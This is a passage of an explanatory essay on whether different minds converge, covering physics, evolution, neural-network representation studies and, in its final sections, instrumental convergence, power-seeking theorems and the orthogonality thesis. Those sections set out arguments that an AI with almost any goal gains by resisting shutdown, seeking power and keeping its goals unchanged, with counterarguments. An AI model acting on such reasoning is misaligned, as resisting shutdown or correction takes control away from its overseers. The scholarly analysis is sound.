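Wolfram draws a much more radical conclusion from small programs. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost any system whose behavior is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other such system, including a brain. A storm's computations would then be as sophisticated as a person's. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram accepts this and describes the weather as an alien intelligence. He thinks people are surrounded by alien minds but cannot relate what these minds do to human purposes.

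If he is right, minds have far less in common than Minsky thought. But the principle concerns how complicated a computation is, whereas intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is the ability to achieve goals. A storm may be as hard to predict as a brain, but it doesn't steer around obstacles to reach a goal. Minsky made a similar reply about coral reefs, which are larger than the pyramids but do not show that coral animals can solve new problems.

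Wolfram also allows that minds more like ours may converge. He believes that the laws of physics an observer finds depend on what kind of observer it is. A very different intelligence might never experience continuous space. But he argues that an observer will arrive at the core of known physics if it can do only a limited amount of computation and believes that it persists through time. Any mind that makes plans and fits inside a finite body would seem to meet both conditions. If so, Wolfram agrees with Minsky about the aliens people are most likely to talk to, although his deduction depends on an unproven theory of physics.

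### One world, one science

The astronomer Carl Sagan expected common ground for a simpler reason, which is that people and aliens live in the same universe, though their bodies, cultures and values may differ. Everywhere, hydrogen absorbs the same wavelengths of light and 7 is prime. Each side's science should therefore describe the same laws, and a message could begin with those laws.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher named this the "one world, one science" argument and rejected it. He held that science comes from an interaction between nature and those who investigate it. Aliens would study the same world, but they might ask about different parts of it, divide it into different concepts and state their results in another form. He also doubted that intelligence must lead to science, because so much depends on a species' makeup and culture. A species in an ocean beneath the ice of some moon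 might know a great deal about pressure and currents but have no astronomy. Its findings and ours could all be true and overlap very little.

Another philosopher, André Kukla, pressed this last difficulty. He argued that Sagan's conclusion fails even if there is one world with one correct science, because two civilisations may have discovered different parts of it. He considered several subjects that both might be bound to know about, including fundamental laws, mathematics, radio and conditions common to both planets, and concluded that none of them solves the problem.

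Suppose that science consisted of a million results, and that two civilisations had each found 1,000 of them at random. On average, they would have just one in common. If each had found 100,000, they would share about 10,000, because the overlap grows with the product of the two numbers. Real discoveries aren't random. Some results, such as the conservation of energy, bear on so many problems that investigators working on different ones would still find them. That makes an overlap more likely, especially between advanced civilisations, but a difference in interests makes it less likely.

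Radio looks like the most promising of these subjects, since anyone whose signal reaches Earth must have built a transmitter. But they could have built it without a theory of electromagnetism. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, an excerpt from their book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), the physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner point out that people made bread, beer and fine swords for thousands of years without knowing why their methods worked. Different societies discovered fermentation independently, long before anyone had seen a microbe.

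Scientific theory speeds up technological progress. Whiteson and Warner recall that doctors once went straight from handling corpses to delivering babies because they did not know how infection spreads. They think a species that understands physical laws is more likely to develop advanced technology, but they don't consider science strictly necessary, even for travel between stars. They think it matters more whether aliens share the human wish to understand nature. Swordsmiths and bakers had that wish too, and made up explanations even when they had no good ones. Whiteson and Warner say no one can know whether the wish is a human peculiarity or a basic feature of intelligence until we encounter aliens.

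### What a capable agent must have learned

A mind that cared only about results might still have to learn how its world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this for an agent in a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

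The agent pursues a given goal by following a fixed rule, with no randomness. A goal may be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

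Someone who knows only how such an agent chooses can then work out how its world behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 30 per cent of the time. Before pushing it 100 times, the robot must press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to aiming for at most k openings, and the right button to aiming for more than k. A perfect robot presses the right button when k is 29 and the left one when k is 30. An observer who varies k can see where the robot switches and learn that the door opens about 30 times in 100. These goals have a depth of 201, because each push counts as two steps and the button as one. For a robot with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the formula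 guarantees an estimate within 0.05 of the true probability. With 10,000 pushes, the estimate would be within 0.005.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the reconstructed models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method depends on long-range goals, however. A second theorem shows that an agent can be perfect at goals it must meet immediately after its first action, yet nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

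Real minds cannot see everything and sometimes act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases, if the failure rate is below one half. The goals in this extension refer to the true states of the world, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly. Both conditions matter for living creatures, which judge success by their senses and have limited time.

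The theorem is a stronger argument for shared knowledge than Sagan's because it starts from what an agent can do, without assuming that the agent is interested in science. But Kukla's problem remains, because an agent only has to know the probabilities that affect the goals it can achieve, and a mind with narrower aims could remain ignorant of the rest. Even a competent agent may miss very rare events.

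Two agents that made the same predictions would not need the same concepts either. Richens and colleagues prove only that the information is present in the agent's choices, and they make no claim about how the agent uses it or what it knows. Their theorem takes the list of states as given, so it cannot show that different minds would divide the world into the same states. In physics, for example, Newton's and Lagrange's versions of mechanics predict the same path for a thrown ball using different concepts. Newton's explains the path by the force on the ball at each moment, while Lagrange's compares whole paths and picks out the one for which a quantity called the action has a special value. Researchers therefore have to measure whether separately trained neural networks form similar concepts.

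The theorem gives even less reason to expect shared values. Its agent gets its goal from outside, so two agents with the same knowledge could use that knowledge for opposite ends, like the two chess engines that differ in one sign.

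## Evidence from evolved animals and trained networks

The capable systems that exist today, evolved animals and trained neural networks, offer evidence about whether minds converge. The strength of this evidence depends on how independently these systems developed. Animals share ancestors and a planet, and networks share training data, designs and makers.

### The case that intelligence repeats

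The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks intelligence is as repeatable as the camera eye. According to the University of Cambridge's account of his book *The Runes of Evolution*, he considers limbs, brains and intelligence "almost guaranteed" on any Earth-like planet. He reasons that only a tiny fraction of the astronomical number of possible forms work, so lineages with different starting points keep arriving at the same few.

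Conway Morris's evidence is a long list of traits that evolved more than once. As he writes in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, jellyfish have camera eyes too, and even some single-celled organisms have a version of one. C4 photosynthesis, a modified way for plants to capture carbon, has evolved scores of times. Sabre teeth appeared in cats and in an extinct group of marsupial-like mammals. At the molecular level, insects smell with a receptor protein that has effectively the same structure as the one other animals use but evolved separately. He thinks intelligence belongs on the list because traits such as playfulness appear in octopuses and some birds as well as in people.

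Stephen Jay Gould, another palaeontologist, argued that accidents matter too much for evolution to repeat itself. If it ran again from the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago, different accidents would produce a different world, almost certainly without anything like human intelligence. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, when most dinosaurs died out, looks like such an accident. Conway Morris replies that the asteroid only sped up changes that would have happened anyway, because mammals were already diversifying, the ancestors of primates had appeared, and later cooling would have favoured warm-blooded animals. He estimates that a mass extinction brings such changes forward by about 50 million years.

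Conway Morris's view makes the apparent absence of aliens puzzling. Many planetary systems are billions of years older than ours, and he thinks a civilisation could spread through the galaxy in about 100 million years. By his reasoning, visitors should have reached Earth by the Cambrian. "We should not be alone, but we are," he says. Conway Morris is a Christian, and he wonders whether the answer is that the universe is more than matter. There are other possible explanations, and his evidence for convergence does not depend on this one.

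### Technology arose once

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne accepts that convergence is common but thinks human intelligence is a bad example of it. On his blog, Why Evolution Is True, he calls it an "evolutionary one-off", like feathers or the elephant's trunk. He also denies that evolution fills every available niche. For example, no snake has evolved to eat grass in 125 million years, though grass has been plentiful. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar point in a 1995 debate with Carl Sagan, guessing that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth and saying that only one had developed the kind of intelligence needed for a civilisation.

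One way to compare traits is to count how many times each evolved independently. In a comment on Coyne's post, Richard Dawkins says that eyes evolved several dozen times, stings about a dozen times, and flight and echolocation four times each. Language with recursive syntax, in which phrases can contain other phrases, evolved once. Dawkins concludes that such language was not inevitable on Earth, but not very unlikely either. Because the universe has so many planets, he thinks human-level minds probably exist elsewhere.

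A count of one is hard to interpret, however. Anyone who asks how often technological intelligence evolves must belong to a species that has it, so people would find exactly one case in their own past whether the chance on each planet was one in two or one in a billion. A second case would be informative, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that such intelligence is rare. The first species to ask the question will always find that it had no predecessors. *Homo sapiens* has existed for less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the time since the Cambrian, so a successor has had little time to evolve. People may also occupy the niche that a second species would need.

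Eyes evolved many times in the half a billion years before humans appeared, so technological intelligence must be much harder to evolve than eyes. Conway Morris himself describes a "yawning chasm" between people and the cleverest animals. No other animal has language, and nearly all of those that recognise themselves in a mirror grew up among humans.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

Coyne and Conway Morris are partly counting different things. Technology arose once, but the ability to solve unfamiliar problems arose several times. New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs to pull insects from holes. Chimpanzees strip stems to fish for termites. Veined octopuses carry coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later shelter inside them. All three animals learn from experience and adapt their behavior when circumstances change.

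Apes and crows have long lives and learn from one another, whereas most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two. Octopuses still behave flexibly, so a long social life is evidently not necessary for flexible behavior. It may be necessary for cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on the tools of the last. Only humans have developed such a culture on a large scale.

Their brains also differ. An ape's cortex is a folded sheet that has six layers of cells in most places. The corresponding part of a crow's brain, the pallium, consists largely of clusters of cells and has no such sheet. Its neurons are also packed much more tightly. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium of a raven, whose whole brain weighs 14 grams. A capuchin monkey has roughly as many in its cortex, but its brain is more than three times as heavy. An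 octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and its central brain forms a ring around its gullet. Each arm can explore and grasp with little direction from the central brain.

Birds and mammals both have circuits that pass sensory information through a similar series of stations in the pallium. Biologists have long disagreed about whether the two groups inherited these circuits or evolved them separately. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared how the circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. They found that the neurons at matching stations form at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. The excitatory neurons, which stimulate other cells, also follow different genetic programmes from early in development. The team concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits independently.

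Another 2025 study, by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, shows how much the two groups nevertheless have in common. Chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other cells, with mammals and reptiles. Many of their excitatory neurons have diverged, but some still resemble cells in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Similar circuits therefore evolved twice from partly inherited components, as camera eyes did.

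### What one tree of life can show

Shared components make the cases less informative. If a trait appears by chance in one lineage out of ten, three independent cases make the odds that a constraint forces it 1,000 times higher. But if the lineages share so much that once one has the trait, each of the others has an even chance of having it too, three cases make those odds only 40 times higher (10 × 2 × 2).

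Conway Morris draws a different lesson from shared components. He calls evolution "lazy" because it keeps finding new uses for old structures. The transparent proteins in the lenses of eyes, for example, first evolved in microorganisms for other purposes, and many of the steps towards a nervous system took place in single-celled life. He argues that such building blocks make complex outcomes at least very probable. This may well be true on Earth, but life on another planet would have its own building blocks, which might make other outcomes probable.

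The timing of large brains raises a similar problem. The last common ancestor of whales and hippos had a brain less than half as big as expected for a mammal of its size, while some dolphins now have brains four to five times as big as expected. Monkeys, apes and elephants also evolved large brains from small-brained ancestors, and most of this growth happened in roughly the last 35 million years. Perhaps nervous systems had to develop for a long time first, and several lineages were approaching the human level when ours reached it, which would support Conway Morris. But a shared change, such as a cooling climate, might have favoured larger brains in all of these lineages at once, so they would not be independent tests.

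Octopuses are the most independent case among these animals. Their last common ancestor with humans lived about 550 million years ago and may have looked like a slug. Octopuses can solve problems, which is good evidence that evolution can reach this ability by more than one route. Their brains are also very unlike ours, which is evidence against a single design. But every animal has had to find food, avoid predators and reproduce. An artificial mind might face none of these pressures, so it could lack even a trait found in every clever animal.

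### How to compare two networks

Neural networks have no biological ancestors, and researchers can examine their internal workings directly. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers. The lists from two networks may differ in length, and the fifth number in one does not correspond to the fifth number in the other. Researchers therefore measure how similar the lists for different inputs are within each network, then compare those similarities across networks.

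Suppose they have 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They give the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language network. For a photograph of a lighthouse, they find the ten nearest pictures in the first network, and the ten captions nearest to the lighthouse's caption in the second. If three items appear in both sets, the lighthouse scores 0.3. In general, item i scores

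s_i = |A_i ∩ B_i| / k

where A_i and B_i are the sets of its k nearest neighbours in the two networks. The average over all the items is the score for the pair. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both networks, and about 0.01 if the networks have nothing in common and k is 10.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to argue that networks are converging. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks closely resembled one another, while the weaker ones varied more. Language networks that were better at predicting text also had more neighbours in common with vision networks. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different data and training goals are all approaching one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that people perceive only shadows of an ideal reality.

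The resemblance between vision and language networks was well above chance but far from complete. The highest score was 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

### Why networks might agree

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so general networks have fewer ways to differ. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which could lead large networks to the same ones, much as Minsky expected simple ideas to recur in different minds.

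They also give a proof for an idealised world, in which each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Their networks learn to tell pairs of items that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. With enough data, such a network gives items a and b a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

plus a constant. Here P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If lightning and rain occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8. Because every event has one picture and one sentence, the probabilities are the same in both forms, and a network that saw only pictures learns the same similarities as one that saw only sentences.

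Colours provide a real example. Huh and colleagues estimated the similarity of colours from how often they appear near each other in images, and compared the results with the similarities between colours in language models. Both sets of similarities roughly matched those that people perceive.

But pictures and sentences usually carry different information. A photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and the experience of watching a total eclipse can't be fully described in words. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps would limit convergence, and found that more detailed captions made the networks more alike. They did not know whether the limit would matter in practice.

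### How much of the likeness survives

A similarity score means little unless one knows what unrelated networks would score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) estimated this baseline in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by shuffling the items so that captions no longer matched their pictures. On some measures, networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers scored higher even then. One of these measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items at once. Networks with more layers also had an advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives two 30-layer networks 900 chances to match by luck.

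Gröger and colleagues rescaled the scores so that zero is the level shuffled items rarely exceed. If a pair scores 0.40 and shuffled items rarely score above 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. They applied this to 204 pairs of one vision network and one language network. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that more capable networks are increasingly alike in which items they place close together, but not in how they arrange the items as a whole.

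*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting neighbours is a local test that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global test that depends on them. The paper therefore introduced a global test that ignores exact distances. For each network, the test joins all 1,024 items with the shortest possible set of links (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two networks share. In the same 204 pairs, this overlap generally grew with ability, just as shared neighbours did.

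A further test required the distances to agree as well. Under a mild rule, which cut a link's value by about 9 per cent if the two networks differed by 10 per cent on its length, both the local and global scores kept more than 80 per cent of their original value. Under a rule ten times as strict, they kept less than 40 per cent. Some fall was certain, because such a rule can only lower a score. But the tendency for more capable networks to be more alike also weakened as the rules became stricter. The networks agree more about which items are neighbours than about how far apart those items are.

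Neither result is settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These made up about 88 per cent of the links the networks shared, so the global test mostly repeats the local one. The researchers also found that correcting the best match among many layers can distort a trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, but it did not reverse the trend when they compared fixed layers. Convergence on the whole arrangement therefore remains possible, but nobody has established it.

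The number of items also makes a large difference. A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain only a few cars, so two networks can agree about a car's neighbours because there is nothing closer to choose. With millions of pictures, a vision network may place a car next to others seen from the same angle, while a language network may place the car's caption next to captions that name the same model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score for a vision and a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour in ten to fewer than one in a hundred.

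Shi and colleagues reply that the ten nearest items out of 15 million lie much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so at least part of the fall comes from using a finer test. They are right, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections just as large. Networks trained on the same kind of material evidently match on fine detail. Vision networks match language networks mainly on broad categories, and their score stayed steady as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten.

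Longer captions did not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to help write captions of up to 500 words, but the networks stopped becoming more alike once the captions reached 100 to 250 words. Stronger language models did not close the gap either. Among 55 models, the recent ones did not continue the earlier trend when the researchers judged ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's world consists largely of differences in warmth, and a bat's of echoes. If Koepke and colleagues are right, two advanced minds with different senses could both have the concept of a car and still disagree about which cars are most alike.

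### Similar questions, different answers

Agreement about inputs would matter less if minds used those inputs differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 language models from eight families. They located each model's decision point, the first layer at which a simple test of the model's internal state could predict better than chance whether its answer would be right. They then used CKA to compare the models, mainly a core group of 14.

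| What Usama and Chang compared | Average similarity (CKA) |
|---|---|
| Layers before the decision point | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision point | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Hard maths problems only | 0.76 |
| Easy maths problems only | 0.89 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| The same models before any training | 0.864 |

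The models represented the questions in much the same way, then diverged as they worked toward an answer. Overall, they were more alike on the problems they failed than on those they solved, the opposite of what one would expect if they were alike because they had all captured reality. Pairs of models that gave different answers were also more similar (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

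Usama and Chang think this happens because a model that cannot solve a problem spreads its attention over the whole question, which blurs the differences between models. Models that succeed focus on particular parts, each in its own way. Maths is the exception, perhaps because there are few correct methods for arithmetic, so successful models have to use similar ones. Usama and Chang proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. It fits Minsky's argument, in which arithmetic was the clearest case of an idea without close alternatives.

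The comparison with untrained models suggests that much of the likeness comes from shared design. Before training, when their internal settings were random and they had learned nothing about the world, the models were more alike than they were afterwards. These scores lack the correction for shuffled items, so they may all be too high. The order is probably right, however, because the overlap in shared neighbours also fell, from 0.592 before training to 0.435 after it.

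Information that models share may still have little influence on what they do. Usama and Chang trained a simple test to predict from one model's internal state whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to another model. The test was right 66 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the information the test relied on, between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of the answers changed, depending on the problems.

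### How separate the networks were

Similarities between trained networks are weak evidence of convergence because the networks are not independent. Nearly all the language models in these studies are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017, and they learned from overlapping collections of internet text. Vision networks learned mainly from photographs of things people thought worth recording, and some also learned from human labels or captions. If a vision network and a language network both represent cats as similar to dogs, it may be because the animals are alike, or because people photograph and write about them in similar ways. Usama and Chang cite research that found overlap in data and tasks to be one of the causes of similarity between models.

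Huh and colleagues recognised some of these problems. AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and certain designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. Both could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Huh and colleagues also expected convergence only in systems that perform many tasks, and they had not yet seen as much convergence in robotics.

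Similarity scores also leave open what the networks' representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state could stand for dogs, in which case the horse is a mistake, or for anything that looks like a dog. Two networks that both have this state will score as perfectly similar, but the score does not show which meaning is right. Landau and Keren argue that deciding between them also requires knowing how the rest of the system uses the state. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still disagree about what the networks are converging towards.

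Comparing animal brains with artificial networks is a better test than comparing two language models, because brains and networks have less in common and neither inherited its wiring from the other. Huh and colleagues note that the early layers of vision networks often contain detectors for edges at particular angles, as do biological visual systems. Evolution and a training algorithm thus reached the same solution from very different starting points. The two cases are not fully independent, though, because the networks learned from photographs, and engineers design cameras to suit human eyes. Edge detection is also one of the first steps in vision, where the structure of light and solid objects leaves few good alternatives, so the similarity says little about whether two minds would draw the same conclusions from what they see.

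## Shared means and different ends

Minds with different goals might still act alike, because some steps are useful for almost any purpose. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument about AI in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He expected advanced systems to share several "drives", meaning tendencies that will appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. He was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and the argument applies to any agent that can plan, with or without such urges.

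Bostrom's thesis is that achieving certain intermediate goals raises an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The usual list of these goals is short, and each has exceptions.

| Shared subgoal | Why it helps with most goals | A case where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal | A better successor with the same goal is ready to take over |
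| Keeping the same final goal | A future self that wants something else will stop working on the present goal | A stronger agent offers a good price for a change |
| Information and better thinking | Better predictions lead to better plans | The answer would not affect any decision |
| Resources | Money, energy and computing power help with many plans | The goal is small and already within reach |
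| Open options | Plans can change when circumstances do | Success depends on a binding promise |

### How survival follows from almost any goal

Take an agent with any goal at all, and let u be the score it gives to an outcome according to that goal. Someone is about to switch it off, and it can either allow this or prevent it. If it stays on, it can choose among several plans, one of which is to do nothing. If it always picks the plan with the highest expected score, then

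V(on) = max_p E[u | p] ≥ E[u | do nothing] = V(off)

Here E[u | p] is the average score the agent expects from plan p, weighted by probability, and V is the value it places on being on or off. The formula is the same whatever the agent wants. Suppose it wants a complete catalogue of the world's beetles, and people have a 5 per cent chance of finishing one if the agent is off. If it stays on, the chance is still 5 per cent if it idles and 60 per cent if it works. An agent that wanted to solve chess would have different numbers, but it would never do worse by staying on, because it could always idle.

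The result has limits. The sign "≥" allows a tie, so an agent that can do nothing more for its goal has no reason to survive. The last step also assumes that an idle agent leaves the world exactly as it would be without the agent. If the beetle experts refused to work while the machine was running, being switched off might be its best option. Bostrom also points out that software can copy itself or move to another body, so it may care less about the survival of any one copy than about whether something will go on pursuing its goal.

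### When power is worth having

Most items on the list are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) worked out when an agent with unknown goals would choose more power. His agent gives every possible outcome a score between 0 and 1 and maximises its expected score. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws the scores at random, without favouring any outcome in advance.

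On Tarsney's simplest definition, an agent gains power if it can do everything it could do before and something else. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one, though it may be indifferent. If the extra power improves its control over outcomes in every direction, it will almost certainly choose that position, and will even take some risk to reach it. More money or computing power might come close to improving control in this way.

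However, real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover all of them and still predict what a random agent will prefer. His proof uses two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. In the "veto" position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the "boost" position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

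| Type of agent | Expected score with veto | Expected score with boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, three score 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't say which position an agent would consider more powerful without knowing something about its goals.

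The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent of Tarsney's kind would want it, unless the agent already had good prospects or would lose too much by trying. He therefore expects the argument to be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI that has a real chance of such power than of one that lives among many rivals of similar strength. One agent's power need not reduce another's. In a group of friends so deferential that any of them could choose the pizza toppings for everyone, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when they want different toppings and stop deferring to one another.

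### From useful to likely

An agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He distinguishes three claims: that some things help with many goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments about AI catastrophe depend on the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences do not establish it.

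One defence starts from how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. He concludes that capable systems need not take instructions so literally. This is a fair objection to assuming that they must, but a model's answer in a conversation is limited evidence of how it would act with real power, and no evidence about minds that never learned from people.

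The other defence is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Suppose one move leads to a region that contains a copy of another region plus extra states. Turner and colleagues proved that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. Being switched off is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most shuffles favour staying on.

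Thorstad objects that the count depends on how we describe the choice. Suppose we replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. But a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in a thousand different states is not much better than being off, so the number of states is a poor guide to its preferences.

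He also doubts that counting shuffled goals reveals much about real agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, however many crimes he could commit instead. His upbringing made him likely to have these values, and training might do the same for an AI. This is a strong objection to any argument that treats all goals as equally likely, but a weaker one to the argument for survival, which compares two options under one goal without counting goals. Agents with very different goals may therefore still share a reason to stay in existence, but whether and how far they act on it depends on what else they want.

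### What a mind could want

Bostrom's other thesis, the orthogonality thesis, holds that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with" nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

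The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, not which are likely. A pack of cards can be in any order, yet a pack fresh from the factory is almost always in the same one. Similarly, how likely a superintelligence is to want only paperclips depends on how it comes about. Bostrom says the thesis does not imply that it is easy to give an AI a goal of one's choice. He suggests predicting an AI's goals from what its designers were trying to build or, if it began as a copy of a human brain, from that brain.

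Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very broad range of goals, and he extends this to superintelligence. This claim is stronger than saying that such AIs are possible, but weaker than saying that they are likely. Even if he is right, the AIs people actually build may have a much narrower range of goals than the ones they could build.

An intelligent mind might start out wanting paperclips, then reconsider and abandon that goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, pictures a mind's final goal as a point that can move through the space of possible goals. Whether minds converge depends on the goals they eventually settle on.

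If nearly every goal is stable, minds can keep the goals they started with. Häggström associates this view with the orthogonality thesis, although Bostrom's version of the thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. If only one goal is stable, every mind that thinks for long enough will end up with it. There could also be a few stable goals, each attracting minds that start with similar ones. Or a mind might never settle on a goal, for example if its only wish were to want something new each day.

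### The titanium cubes

The most common argument that minds could settle on many different goals is that a mind uses its present goal to judge any proposal to change it. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Someone tells it how delightful happiness is and suggests that it rebuild itself to want happiness instead.

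Suppose the AI expects to make 1,000 tonnes of cubes if it stays as it is, and 400 tonnes if it becomes a happiness-seeker that spends part of its resources on enjoying itself. It can also foresee that its future self would be glad of the change and would refuse to go back. But it chooses whichever action leads to more cubes, so it stays as it is, however satisfied its future self would be.

Yudkowsky and Soares then reverse the offer and imagine an alien giving you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. Once you had taken it, you would not ask anyone to cure you, since a cure would mean fewer cubes, but that is no reason to take the pill now. They also note that the chess program Stockfish plays better than any human without being happy or sad, so a mind may not need happiness to work well.

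The example assumes that the AI has one fixed standard, knows what it is, and applies it to every decision, including decisions about itself. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors challenged this in an exchange with Häggström, asking why a superintelligent paperclip-maker could not realise that protecting ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did change its mind, its goal must have been to make paperclips only until something worthier came along. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like making paperclips, which is the point in dispute.

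Real goals may be less tidy. People often let their own goals drift, and Bostrom suggests this is partly because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the first superintelligence to resemble the cube-maker, and they accept that an AI's goals could conflict and evolve. They think that training a system to use scarce resources efficiently tends to make its preferences consistent enough to be represented by a single score. Until then, the argument from the cubes would not fully apply, because the AI would have no single standard for judging a change.

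Even a perfectly consistent agent would sometimes change its goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI captures the paperclip-maker and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the paperclip-maker refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip-maker rewrites itself. Häggström adds that an agent following functional decision theory, which is partly designed to make blackmail pointless, might refuse.

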